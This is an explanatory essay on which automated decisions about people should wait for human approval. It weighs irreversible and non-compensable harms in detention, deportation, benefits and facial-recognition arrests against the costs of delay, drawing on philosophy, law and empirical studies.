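# Irreversible and non-compensable harms: which automated decisions should wait for human approval

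## Approval before action and review afterwards

Automated decision-making uses software, from simple rules to machine learning, to make or prepare decisions about people. Public authorities use it to assess benefit claims and to estimate risk in policing and child protection. Companies use it to grant credit and screen job applicants. All such systems make mistakes. An organisation can have a person check a decision before it takes effect or review it afterwards, and the choice matters more for some mistakes than for others.

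Suppose an agency pays an allowance to people waiting for a residence permit and also removes people who have no right to stay. Its software confuses two claimants who share a name and a birth date, and stops the wrong woman's allowance. She telephones, an official finds the mistake, and a week later the agency pays her what she missed. In another case, the software makes the same kind of mistake and records a man's valid permit as expired. The agency removes him from the country, and his appeal succeeds a year later.

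Both decisions were adverse actions, which take away or refuse a person something such as liberty, residence, custody of a child, money or a service. In both cases the agency relied on retrospective review, in which a person examines a decision after it has taken effect, through an appeal, complaint or audit. The alternative is prior approval, in which a person must agree before an automated decision takes effect. If an official had opened the man's file before the flight, they might have seen the valid permit in a few minutes.

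### What each form of oversight can reach

Prior approval can stop an error before it harms anyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, considers the time before action the most important for a human check. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes this time as the "critical window" in which an operator can intervene before an output takes effect.

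Prior approval delays every case, including those the software decided correctly. Suppose the imaginary agency's software takes 10,000 adverse actions a month and gets one in a hundred wrong. If an official spends fifteen minutes on each file, prior approval takes 2,500 hours of work a month and holds up 9,900 correct decisions for a chance to catch 100 wrong ones. It may also wear out the officials. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI systems that act for their users, warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. An agency that sends every file to its officials may therefore check the few most important ones less well.

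Retrospective review does not delay decisions, but it can address only the errors that someone finds. One way to look for errors is to sample decisions, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example rate. If the agency's auditors sampled randomly at that rate, they would read 1,000 decisions a month and could expect to find 10 of the 100 errors. The other 90 would go undetected unless someone else noticed them.

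The person harmed is usually the one who has to seek a review afterwards. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals, and found that 12 explicitly let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision made by software alone. He objects that this right puts the burden on people whom the decision has already hurt, that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it, and that remedies can come slowly even for those who do. The woman in the example had a telephone and a patient official, but the man had to fight his case from another country.

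Organisations may not report their own mistakes either. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the US securities filings of the companies that had supplied or used those systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. This is limited evidence on this point, since securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a company can admit a mistake elsewhere. The incidents also came from public databases, so the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

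Retrospective review has an advantage besides speed, because it can use evidence that was unavailable when the decision was made. An appellant can bring documents that were never in the file, and an auditor who reads hundreds of decisions together may see that the software regularly confuses people from a community with few surnames. An official who approves files one at a time would probably miss this pattern, so an agency that adopts prior approval still needs review afterwards.

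### Reversal and payment

An agency that finds an error can repair it in two ways. It can reverse the decision, for example by resuming an allowance or cancelling a removal order, and it can pay the person for any harm that remains. If an agency wrongly stopped a woman's allowance for a week and her bank charged her for a failed rent transfer, the agency can resume the allowance and reimburse her for the charge, which leaves her roughly where she would have been without the error.

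Reversing the decision restores the man's right to live in the country, and payment can replace a year's wages, but neither gives him back the year his daughter spent without him. Irreversible harm is harm that remains after the agency has withdrawn the decision and undone its direct effects. Non-compensable harm is harm for which no payment would leave the person as well off as before. The two often occur together, but a harm can be irreversible and still largely compensable. If the man's employer has filled his post, for example, reversal will not return it to him, but money may make up for most of the loss.

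Where a harm is both irreversible and non-compensable, a successful appeal establishes that the agency was wrong but does little to restore or make up for what the person has lost. Real cases are harder to sort this way than the example suggests. If the woman's landlord had evicted her during that week, her case would have looked much more like the man's. Sorting cases well requires some tests of reversibility.

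### Wrongful action and wrongful omission

So far the agency has made only one kind of error, wrongful action, by moving against people it should have left alone. It can also commit a wrongful omission by failing to act when it should, or by acting too late. Examples include a dispatch system sending an ambulance too late and an application for emergency aid going unanswered. Refusing an application counts as an action here, because the agency has made a decision that the applicant can contest.

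Reducing missed dangers tends to increase false alarms, and reducing false alarms tends to increase missed dangers. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, notes that a system designed to minimise misses above all else will probably produce frequent false alarms, which people then ignore or turn off. The problem is worst when the event is rare, because most alarms are then false even if the detector is good. The same tradeoff applies to risk scores, which estimate how likely an outcome is for a person or family. If a child protection office lowers the score at which it investigates, it misses fewer children in danger but investigates more families without cause.

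Requiring approval before an automated system acts can prevent wrongful actions, but it can also cause wrongful omissions, because justified actions must wait for approval too. It does not help when the software fails to propose a justified action, such as a warning, because officials then have nothing to review.

Review afterwards can catch failures to act, but complaints are a poor way of finding them, because a family that no one visited may not know that a computer scored it. Audits have to look for these cases deliberately. The EDPS accordingly lists the inclusion of both negative and positive outcomes as a feature of good sampling.

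### Deciding, recommending and ranking

The effect of human approval depends on the software's role. The software may make decisions that take effect automatically, recommend decisions for an official to make, or rank cases so that officials know which to open first.

Engineers use finer scales, such as the FAA's ten levels of automation, which range from no assistance to action without human intervention. Prior approval is near the middle, where the system executes an action once the user approves it. One level higher, the user has a limited time to veto the action, so an official who is away from the desk has in effect agreed. At the next level, the system acts and then informs the user, who can only review the action afterwards.

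The FAA advised that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. This is one level of automation below prior approval, because the person must carry out the action rather than approve one the software has already prepared. The advice covered aviation systems and was based on risk in general. It did not treat irreversible harm separately.

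In practice a recommendation can work much like a decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. It cites a news article for this, so the case is suggestive at best. It still seems sensible, as the EDPS concludes, for an organisation to treat and oversee a system as if it decided alone when officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

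Ranking can leave people without help, though it looks the most harmless of the three. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model that scores households for humanitarian aid and may queue them for human review but not reject them. Its developers validated the model on a synthetic population, so the paper shows one way to divide the work between software and people, but not how well that division performs in the field. If the aid runs out before the queue does, the household at the end receives nothing, although no one decided to refuse it. Social networks face a similar difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that software determines which suspect posts reach a human moderator. Moderators who judge every post in their queue therefore have no control over the posts left out of it.

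### Approving a system and approving a decision

A person can approve a system once, before an organisation uses it, or approve each of its decisions. Green wants governments to rely on approval of the system. He reads the research as showing that people oversee individual decisions badly, deferring to wrong advice and overriding good advice. He therefore thinks that requiring an official to agree to each decision mostly gives agencies a false sense of security.

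He calls his proposal institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human check it plans to use works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, whom the EDPS quotes, also argues that some protection has to come before use. Because the damage from government algorithms can be vast and irreversible, she argues, "mere reliance on ex post remedies is insufficient". She would also keep and strengthen remedies after the fact.

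Approving a system and approving a decision catch different faults. A panel that reviews a whole system can discover that it applies an unlawful rule or works badly for one group, and this takes no more work as the number of decisions grows. But approving a system means accepting some rate of error. A panel that accepts one wrong decision in a hundred cannot know which decisions will be wrong, so someone has to check individual files to find them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that system-level oversight scales but "sees individual harm late". It recommends approving and monitoring the system as a whole, and also involving a person in each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

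Green's objection still has force. If officials seldom catch errors, prior approval does little more than cause delay, so any rule requiring it has to address whether officials can catch them in practice. It does not follow that software should act alone. Green concludes that an algorithm too poor to trust without a person should not be used even with one. Similarly, the EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the fault. Approval of individual decisions is then a safeguard against the errors that a reasonably good system still makes. The rest of the discussion mainly concerns this kind of approval.

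Not every automated action can wait for human approval. AI agents are systems that carry out chains of steps, such as sending messages, changing records and making payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps alone. For an agent that works through a long task, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction". Even an organisation that would like a person to approve every action therefore has to choose which ones must wait.

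### For which harms must the person come first?

The imaginary agency's two errors suggest, as a first answer, that a person should approve an action beforehand when neither reversal nor payment could repair a mistake. But waiting can also cause irreparable harm, such as when the delayed action is a rescue. Someone drawing the line for a real system can work through the question in this order.

1. Sort the harm. Could the organisation undo it, or pay for it, and would an appeal come soon enough for either?
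2. Find out what is known about that kind of harm. Wrongful detention, deportation, the removal of children, benefit cuts that end in eviction, and deaths each have their own evidence, of uneven quality.
3. Count the harm of waiting, including the people whom a delayed decision would have helped.
4. Weigh the one against the other, with numbers where they exist.
5. Check what the law requires. Some laws demand a human decision above a certain threshold, and some let a system grant a request but never refuse it.
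6. Choose a form of approval, and then test whether the people who give it actually catch errors.

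## How to tell whether a harm can be undone or paid for

A harm can be undone if withdrawing the wrong decision, once the organisation admits the mistake, would put the person back where they were. Any harm that remains can be paid for if money would make up for it. An organisation can apply both tests to a whole class of decisions before its software goes live.

### What withdrawal brings back

An organisation can reverse almost anything in its own records. It can cancel an order, correct an entry or restore an entitlement. When the man in the example won his appeal, the agency could mark his permit as valid the same day, but he was still abroad, and his employer, his landlord and his daughter's school controlled much of what he had lost.

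It helps to list what the person had before the decision, and to separate what the organisation can give back from what depends on somebody else. An agency that wrongly stops an allowance can resume it, but it usually cannot restore a tenancy the person lost as a result, because a landlord who has let the flat to another family has no reason to evict them over the agency's mistake.

Each item on the list also needs a date after which reversing the decision would no longer undo the harm. A tenant may keep a home for some weeks after missing a payment, and a worker may keep a job after a few days' absence. If people usually win their appeals after that date, the right to appeal does not make the decision reversible in practice.

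### What money can replace

Compensation is needed for any harm that remains after a decision is withdrawn. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to the same ends, such as an artificial limb for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation helps them pursue different ends that leave them, in their own judgment, as well off as before. His example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

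Welfare economists, as Goodin describes them, see no reason to prefer one form of compensation to the other. If a person likes the new situation as much as the old one, the payment has worked, and the cheaper form will do. Goodin answers that a government that forces this exchange on someone rearranges that person's life without permission. He compares it to selling a house for an exceptionally good price without asking the owner, who might have agreed. He objects that the payment is of the wrong kind, not that such losses are infinitely large, which would mean refusing any gain, however great, to avoid the smallest sacrifice.

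He finds the same preference in existing policy. An Oxford team studied 18 forms of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain in the late 1970s, and only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties. This is weak evidence for a moral principle, since governments may also avoid such payments because they are expensive and hard to assess.

Goodin takes a more persuasive example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies that a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her. Yet she might sensibly insure only her medical bills, because $100,000 from an insurer would not give her back the breast.

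A practical test for sorting decisions is whether money could replace what the person lost, as it can for most things that have a market. It can replace lost wages and bank charges, but not a year with a daughter.

It is harder to say whether the loss of a home can be compensated. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents what price would compensate them for moving away, 8% said they would not move at any price. Goodin takes them to mean that no sum could replace friends and other things they would lose, even if £5 million would leave them better off in some sense. Madock's *The Irreplaceability of Place* (2021) applies Goodin's distinction to people who lose their homeland, and suggests that the concept of compensation may not apply to that loss.

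Goodin concludes that preventing an irreplaceable loss is better than paying for it. An organisation should still pay what it can after a mistake, but it cannot treat that future payment as permission to risk the loss. He argues that giving a soldier's widow £100,000 is quite different from using that sum to decide whether to buy soldiers flak jackets. Likewise, an agency could not justify skipping the check on removal orders by setting up a fund for people it removes in error.

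Goodin allows that building the airport might have been right on balance, despite such losses. An irreplaceable loss is therefore a strong reason to check first, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Stopping an act or charging for it

The philosopher Robert Nozick gives a different argument for prevention in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a society without a state, in which some people enforce their own rights and others pay a protective association to defend theirs. The association could let the independents punish its clients and check afterwards whether they had punished the right person, but by then the client might be seriously injured or dead. "Must one wait to act until afterwards?" he asks. An organisation faces the same question when it decides whether people should approve its software's decisions in advance or review them afterwards.

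Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves a victim no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He argues that for some injuries no payment is enough, so a society that permits harmful acts only if the offender pays full compensation in effect forbids the acts that cause those injuries.

He would also prohibit some acts that money could compensate for, because people fear them. Suppose a man learns that someone may break his arm next month and that he will receive $2,000 if it happens. He would spend the month afraid, even if he thought $2,000 was fair compensation. He would hardly worry if he heard that someone might take his car on similar terms. A system that allowed assaults as long as the victims were compensated would also frighten people who were never attacked, and they would receive nothing.

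One way to check whether money can make up for a harm is to ask whether people would dread the decision even if they knew the organisation would pay them in full for a mistake. Most would dread a wrongful arrest but not a delayed refund. However, Nozick concedes that fear may depend on what people grew up with, so people used to rough treatment by officials might report less dread without suffering less harm.

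Lawyers describe a similar choice using terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, nobody may take what belongs to a person without first agreeing a price with them. Under a liability rule, others may take it and pay a value set by a court. A Truth on the Market blog post of the same name explains that property rules suit things whose value is hard to set beforehand and where bargaining is cheap, while liability rules suit things with a clearer value and where bargaining is costly.

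An agency that lets software act alone and compensates people for its mistakes is in effect protecting their rights with a liability rule, which allows a right to be taken without the holder's consent if the holder is compensated. Requiring an official's approval first does not give people the protection of a property rule, which would require the consent of the person who stands to lose.

### What courts mean by irreparable

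Courts have long asked whether money can make up for a harm. In the United States, a litigant who wants a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side until the court decides the case, traditionally has to show four things. The advocacy group Public Knowledge lists them as a likely win, irreparable injury without the order, a balance of hardships in the litigant's favour, and a public interest in granting the order. An injury is irreparable if damages would not make up for it. Brooks (2023) argues that judges should also weigh option value, the value of keeping a choice open, because they can reconsider the matter later.

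Scholars disagree about how much force the irreparable injury rule has. Laycock (1990) argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that it was dead. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) counts eleven later cases in which the US Supreme Court entrenched the related requirement that a claimant have no adequate remedy in damages.

Some courts have presumed irreparable harm instead of requiring proof of it. According to Public Knowledge, this reduced the four things a plaintiff had to show in copyright cases to one, that they were likely to win. DiSarro (2013) argues against a similar presumption in constitutional cases, where some courts treat any violation of a right as irreparable. An organisation that labels every decision touching a right as irreversible makes the same kind of presumption, and ends up sending nearly every file to its officials.

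The word "irreparable" also covers different kinds of harm that an organisation should keep apart. *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, an economic analysis of business disputes, separates harm that is hard to measure from harm that the wrongdoer cannot afford to pay for. Whether a harm is hard to measure is a poor guide to whether money can make up for it. Money can replace a shopkeeper's lost profits even if they are hard to estimate, but it cannot give a father back the 365 days he spent away from his daughter, which are easy to count. The wrongdoer's ability to pay matters more, because if a company goes bankrupt before it pays the people its software harmed, they bear a loss that money could have covered.

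### Is every loss of time irreversible?

A critic might object that no harm is fully reversible, because nobody gets time back. The woman whose allowance stopped for a week spent part of that week worrying and telephoning, and the agency cannot return those hours. If any loss that remains after the correction makes a harm irreversible, then every harm is irreversible, and we cannot use the word to identify which decisions need approval first.

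The usual reply is that irreversibility counts only together with severity and duration. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions, for instance, grade effects by both reversibility and duration. Similarly, a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show four things, and irreparable injury is only one of them. On this view, the woman's lost hours are permanent but too slight to matter much.

A short-lived decision can cause lasting harm, as when the police hold a man for one night and he loses his job over it. Duration must therefore mean how long the harm lasts, not how long the decision was in force. Small losses can also add up. If faulty software wastes an afternoon for each of 100,000 claimants, the total loss is large, although no single loss would pass any threshold of severity. Testing the software before use is a better remedy for that than having a person approve each case.

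The reply also leaves open when a harm becomes severe, but Goodin's distinction helps. The woman lost some hours and then went on with the same plans, whereas the man missed a year of his daughter's childhood that he cannot get back. Lost time matters most when it prevents someone from doing something they could do only then. Careful people will still disagree about some cases, such as a missed school term. The critic is right that reversibility comes in degrees, but an organisation can rank decisions by degree, and a year's wrongful removal is far less reversible than a week's delay in an allowance.

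### Deadlines, deaths and cascades

People can lose evidence as well as tenancies and jobs. If the only witness who could confirm a claimant's story has moved away, the reviewer may never learn that the decision was wrong.

An organisation can add up the delays in its process to estimate whether corrections will come in time. Suppose that a letter takes 5 days to reach a tenant, an appeal takes 56 days and the correction takes another 7, for a total of 68 days. If the landlord can let the flat again after 45 days, the correction comes 23 days too late. Faster review can sometimes replace prior approval. If the agency halved the time for appeals to 28 days, the total would fall to 40, and tenants who appealed promptly would keep their homes.

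Some claimants die before they get redress. Paying the estate may help the family and gives the organisation a reason to be careful, but it does nothing for the claimant. Nozick suggests that people could benefit while alive by selling the right to such a payment to a company that buys many of them. That might work for a familiar risk such as a fatal accident, but a pensioner is unlikely to find a buyer for a claim over an error an agency has not yet made. When claimants are old or very ill, the organisation has to compare how long an appeal takes with how long they may have left to live.

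In a cascade, a reversible loss causes later losses that reversing the first does not undo. For example, a stopped allowance can lead to unpaid rent, then eviction, and perhaps a lost job. Someone who looks only at the first loss will wrongly classify the decision as reversible. Counting every conceivable consequence would make all decisions irreversible, so a workable limit is to count a later loss only if it commonly follows for the people concerned and usually arrives before a correction would.

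Whether a harm can be paid for depends heavily on who suffers it. Nozick's measure of compensation assumes that victims take reasonable precautions and adjust their affairs to limit the damage. A household with three months' rent in the bank can do that, unlike one with no savings. An agency may therefore have to classify the same decision differently for each household.

### Eleven decisions sorted

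The results below are judgements reached by applying the test, and evidence about a particular country or group could change them.

| Decision | Reversal | Payment | Time limit | Who bears the remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the allowance of someone with savings | Restores the income | Covers charges and interest | When the savings run out | Claimant, slightly | Reparable |
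| Stopping the allowance of someone without savings | Restores the income, but not a lost tenancy | Covers arrears, but not the home | When the landlord can let the flat again | Claimant and household | Borderline |
| Suspending a trader's online account | Restores the account and its data | Covers lost sales | When the company deletes the data or the business fails | Trader and staff | Reparable |
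| Paying a benefit to someone with no right to it | Agency can ask for the money back | Covers the whole loss | When the recipient has spent it | Public, or a recipient who must repay | Reparable |
| Rejecting a job application | Works while the post is open | Covers some lost wages | When the employer fills the post | Applicant | Borderline |
| Holding a traveller for an hour's questioning | Ends the questioning | Covers a missed flight | When the flight leaves | Traveller | Borderline |
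| Evicting a tenant | Works while the flat is empty | Covers moving costs and higher rent | When a new tenant moves in | Tenant and household | Irreparable |
| Detaining someone overnight | Ends the detention, but returns no time | Offers some solace | None: harm starts at once | Detainee and family | Irreparable |
| Removing someone from the country | Allows a return, perhaps much later | Covers fares and wages | Departure | Person and family | Irreparable |
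| Taking a child from its parents | Returns the child, but not the time apart | Covers little | None: harm starts at once | Child and parents | Irreparable |
| Sending no ambulance to an emergency | Works only if help still arrives in time | Supports survivors | Minutes | Patient and family | Irreparable |

Some of the firmer results are debatable. US courts do not always treat deportation as irreparable, and someone with few ties to the country who can return within a month loses less than the man in the example. The ambulance case shows a limit of sorting harms this way, because requiring prior approval would make that error more likely.

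Most of the borderline results depend on dates. If a claimant has no savings, the agency should treat stopping the allowance like an eviction unless it can correct an error before the landlord acts. The traveller's hour is borderline because of its severity. It is a short loss of liberty, but a more serious one if the traveller was on the way to a funeral.

The job application is also difficult because nobody can say afterwards which applicants would have been hired without the error. Most would not have been, so each lost a chance at the job rather than the job itself. An employer can at least restore that chance by keeping the post open until it has answered complaints.

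## Detention and wrongful imprisonment

An authority that has detained the wrong person can release them as soon as it finds the mistake, but even a few days in jail can change how a criminal case ends and whether the person has a job years later. Long imprisonment does far more harm, and compensation schemes exclude many people and keep others waiting for years.

### A few days in jail

The effects of detention are hard to measure by comparing detained defendants with released ones, because judges tend to detain people who have longer records or face stronger evidence, and courts would convict more of those people anyway. Economists instead use the element of chance in how some US courts assign bail judges. These courts assign them by rota, and some judges detain many more people than others, so similar defendants are jailed or released depending on who is on duty after their arrest.

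Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, applied this method to about 420,000 court cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, and used tax records to follow the defendants afterwards. For each defendant, they measured how strict the judge was relative to colleagues in the same court and period. They used only the judge's other cases, because a defendant with a terrible record would otherwise make the judge look stricter.

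Suppose a strict and a lenient judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge detains 500 people and the lenient one 400. Courts later convict 540 of the strict judge's defendants and 526 of the lenient judge's. The 100 extra detentions come with 14 extra convictions, so detention raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points for the people the two judges would treat differently.

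Dobbie and colleagues found roughly that effect in the version they published in 2018, and most of it came from guilty pleas. Detention also made people about 9 points less likely to have a formal job three to four years after the bail hearing, and it reduced the benefits they received through work and the tax system. In an earlier draft, they had called the evidence on jobs and benefits only suggestive.

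*A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) argues that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations, and that the conviction then makes it harder to find work. A detained defendant who is offered a short sentence may be able to go home by pleading guilty, but stays in jail until the trial begins if they refuse. The paper cites 23 interviews with people who had pleaded guilty, some of whom described this pressure. It also cites Leslie and Pope's study of New York, which found that defendants were more likely to plead guilty or be convicted if they came before a judge who detained more people. An innocent person who gives in to this pressure leaves jail with a conviction, which is far harder to undo than the detention.

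*Compounding Injustice* (2020) summarises other American studies, which found that detention leads to longer sentences and higher court fees. Their findings on reoffending differ. Research in Philadelphia and Texas found that detention increased it, while Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect.

These results have limits as a guide to which detentions need human approval first. They describe defendants, both guilty and innocent, for whom release was a close call, in a system that relies heavily on plea bargains. Dobbie and colleagues also counted people as released if they left jail within three days, so their estimates do not show the effect of a single night in jail.

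A wrongful arrest can do serious harm even when the detention is short. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that deputies in Jacksonville wrongly arrested a supermarket assistant manager, whom it calls Nick, for soliciting a child online. He spent one night in jail before his wife bailed him out. A court then ordered him to live apart from his two children, the younger seven months old, and the family lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped the case.

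Detention also prevents some harm. Dobbie and colleagues found that it reduced pretrial crime and missed court dates. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of New York's Bail Reform* (2021) notes that releasing more people should be expected to increase the number of re-arrests, though it found no statistically significant change in overall crime after New York ended cash bail for most lesser charges.

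### Who gets paid for years in prison

In England and Wales, the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* requires the justice secretary to compensate people whose convictions a court has reversed because a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that there was a miscarriage of justice. In October 2025 Parliament raised the maximum from £1 million to £1.3 million for people who had spent at least ten years in prison, and from £500,000 to £650,000 for everyone else (Hansard, 2025). Salford Now (2025) reported that this was the first increase since the caps began in 2008. Consumer prices had risen by well over 30% since then, so the new maximums are worth less than the original ones were in 2008.

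Many people whose convictions are overturned receive nothing. The ministry's *Greater compensation for victims of Miscarriages of Justice* explains that the new fact must show beyond reasonable doubt that the applicant did not commit the offence. Courts usually overturn convictions because they are unsafe, a much lower standard. Victor Nealon spent 17 years in prison before new DNA evidence led the Court of Appeal to quash his conviction, but the ministry refused to pay him because the evidence did not prove his innocence beyond reasonable doubt. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint about the test. People who win an ordinary appeal, lodged within 28 days of conviction, normally do not qualify even if they can prove their innocence.

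In the United States, a federal law and varying state laws provide compensation for wrongful imprisonment. The federal law covers people convicted in federal courts and pays up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or up to $100,000 for each year on death row. Florida also pays $50,000 a year, according to FOX 35's *Central Florida man wrongfully convicted of murder could receive $1M*. In a 2026 decision, the California Victim Compensation Board proposed $680,400 for 4,860 days, which is $140 a day or about $51,000 a year.

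Where a state caps total compensation, people get less per year the longer they were imprisoned. Massachusetts pays at most $1 million, so someone who served 41 years would get about $24,000 for each. The state Senate voted in November 2026 to replace the cap with $115,000 a year (Quemere, 2026, *Mass. Senate passes bill to increase compensation for victims of wrongful convictions*). The same person would then get about $4.7 million, but the House still has to agree. Louisiana pays much less. A man who spent 42 years in prison there can claim up to $480,000, about $11,000 a year.

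*He's Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned* (Webster, 2026) describes a Louisiana man who has received none of that money. It reports that the state's attorney general maintains that he and others are guilty, and has opposed all but one of 23 claims from people whose convictions courts had vacated. Missouri is likewise refusing $2.4 million to two men who spent a combined 38 years in prison, according to *Missouri Wrongfully Locked These Men Up for Years* (Moore, 2026). States have a reason to ask for proof, since courts sometimes overturn the convictions of guilty people. But an innocent person may be unable to prove their innocence decades later, when witnesses have died and police have thrown evidence away.

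Some compensation laws exclude people for reasons unrelated to innocence. A Maryland judge refused Tyrone Jones's claim because state law at the time classed his offence, conspiracy to commit murder, as a misdemeanour, although he had received a life sentence and served 3,611 days. Legislators changed the law, and Jones was paid almost 15 years after his release (The Banner, *Free for 15 years, Tyrone Jones finally compensated for wrongful conviction*). California closed 64 claims in 2025–26 and rejected 59 because they would not have qualified even if everything in them were true. Many of those probably came from people the law was never meant to cover, and others were incomplete, so the figure does not show that the state turned away 59 innocent people.

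California often rejects claims because the claimant did not have a felony conviction and a prison sentence, a requirement that matters especially for automated decisions. The British scheme also requires a conviction. Someone like Nick, whom the police arrested and prosecutors later cleared, falls outside both schemes, however much he lost. He can sue, but he must usually prove that officials broke the law, not just that they arrested the wrong man.

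### Andrew Malkinson's claim

Andrew Malkinson served 17 years for a rape in Salford that he did not commit. He left prison in December 2020. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction in 2023 after DNA evidence pointed to another man, whom a jury convicted in May 2026. His solicitors, Hickman & Rose, announced in *Andrew Malkinson awarded statutory compensation in miscarriage of justice claim* (2025) that his claim for statutory compensation had succeeded in February 2025.

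He then received a six-figure interim payment, more than four years after leaving prison. In the meantime he had relied on welfare and lived for a time in a tent. According to the news site UKNIP, he was still waiting for the final award in May 2026, and up to £10,000 in legal and expert fees would be deducted from it. He would have faced a further deduction if the government had not changed the rules in August 2023. Until then, as The Justice Gap's *'A Prolonged Kidnapping'* explains, officials could subtract the living costs a person had "saved" by being in prison.

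Suppose he receives the full £1.3 million, and that he would otherwise have earned £30,000 a year. His lost wages come to £510,000, which leaves £790,000, or about £46,000 for each year in prison. Some people might accept that sum for a year away from home, but hardly anyone would if it came with a rape conviction. He also still has mental health problems and says he is angry about what happened. The award can replace his wages and buy him a house, but it cannot restore the years he spent in prison, including his forties.

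Malkinson is also unusual among applicants in receiving any compensation. He has said that 93% of wrongly imprisoned people receive nothing. That figure depends on whom one counts as wrongly imprisoned, but The Justice Gap's *Andrew Malkinson to finally receive initial payout* likewise describes him as one of a tiny number of people compensated in the past decade.

### Does payment restore people?

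The psychiatrist Adrian Grounds, in *Psychological Consequences of Wrongful Conviction and Imprisonment* (2004), assessed 18 men after their release. He diagnosed lasting personality change in 14 of them and post-traumatic stress disorder in 12. Many had trouble with ordinary tasks and with families who had grown used to living without them. Wildeman, Costelloe and Schehr, in *Experiencing Wrongful and Unlawful Conviction* (2011), surveyed 55 people who had been officially cleared after a conviction and found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in more than a quarter. Symptoms of depression and anxiety were more common.

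Neither group was a random sample. Grounds saw men who had been referred to him for assessment, who may have been worse off than most, and surveys miss people who are unwilling to answer or cannot be reached. The studies therefore show that severe harm can last for years after release, but not how common it is. Neither compared wrongly convicted prisoners with others who had served as long, so it is hard to separate the effect of injustice from that of prison. They also didn't measure the same people before and after payment, so they don't show how much money helps.

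*Compensation Statutes and Post-Exoneration Offending* (Mandery, Shlosberg, West and Callaghan, 2013) examined the criminal records of 118 exonerees from four US states. Those who had received more than $500,000 offended less after release than those who had received less or nothing. Smaller payments seemed to make little difference.

The finding is plausible, because half a million dollars can pay for a home and some years without work. But the payments were not random. People with larger awards may have spent longer in prison and come out older, and older people commit fewer crimes. Some states also refuse to pay people who have other convictions, so a tendency to offend might keep a person from being paid, rather than lack of payment leading to crime. The study suggests that large payments help but doesn't establish by how much.

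There is less doubt that the money matters to the people it is meant for. Jones called his award life-changing and planned to go back to school. He also valued the declaration of innocence that came with it, the first he had received from any official, and said he had not been ready for "the feeling of one single judge believing in me." Alvin Jardine, who spent 20 years in prison in Hawaii, had planned to buy a house and a truck. Civil Beat's *Hawaii wrongly jailed him for 20 years* (2026) reports that he fought for payment for about a decade while struggling with poverty and trauma, and was found dead at 56, shortly before legislators were due to approve $600,000.

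This is a strong argument for paying more people, sooner and with less dispute, but as Goodin argued, the prospect of payment does not justify risking the loss.

### Arrests that start with a face match

Automated systems rarely imprison anyone by themselves, but they can pick the person the police arrest. Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most like the suspect, often with a similarity score. The score measures how closely two pictures match, so a score of 85% does not mean an 85% chance that the police have found the right person. Several innocent people in a large database may resemble the suspect, and the software may return one of them even when the suspect is not in the database.

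Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes the wrongful detention of Jalil Richardson. After someone sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, the sheriff's office ran an image of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup.

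The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted 15 such wrongful arrests in the United States when it announced a lawsuit for another Florida man, Robert Dillon, in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). By late September 2026 the count had reached at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. These are only the known cases. An ACLU lawyer says that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of the software, and a defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never learn that it was used. No one publishes the number of American searches, so the count cannot show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

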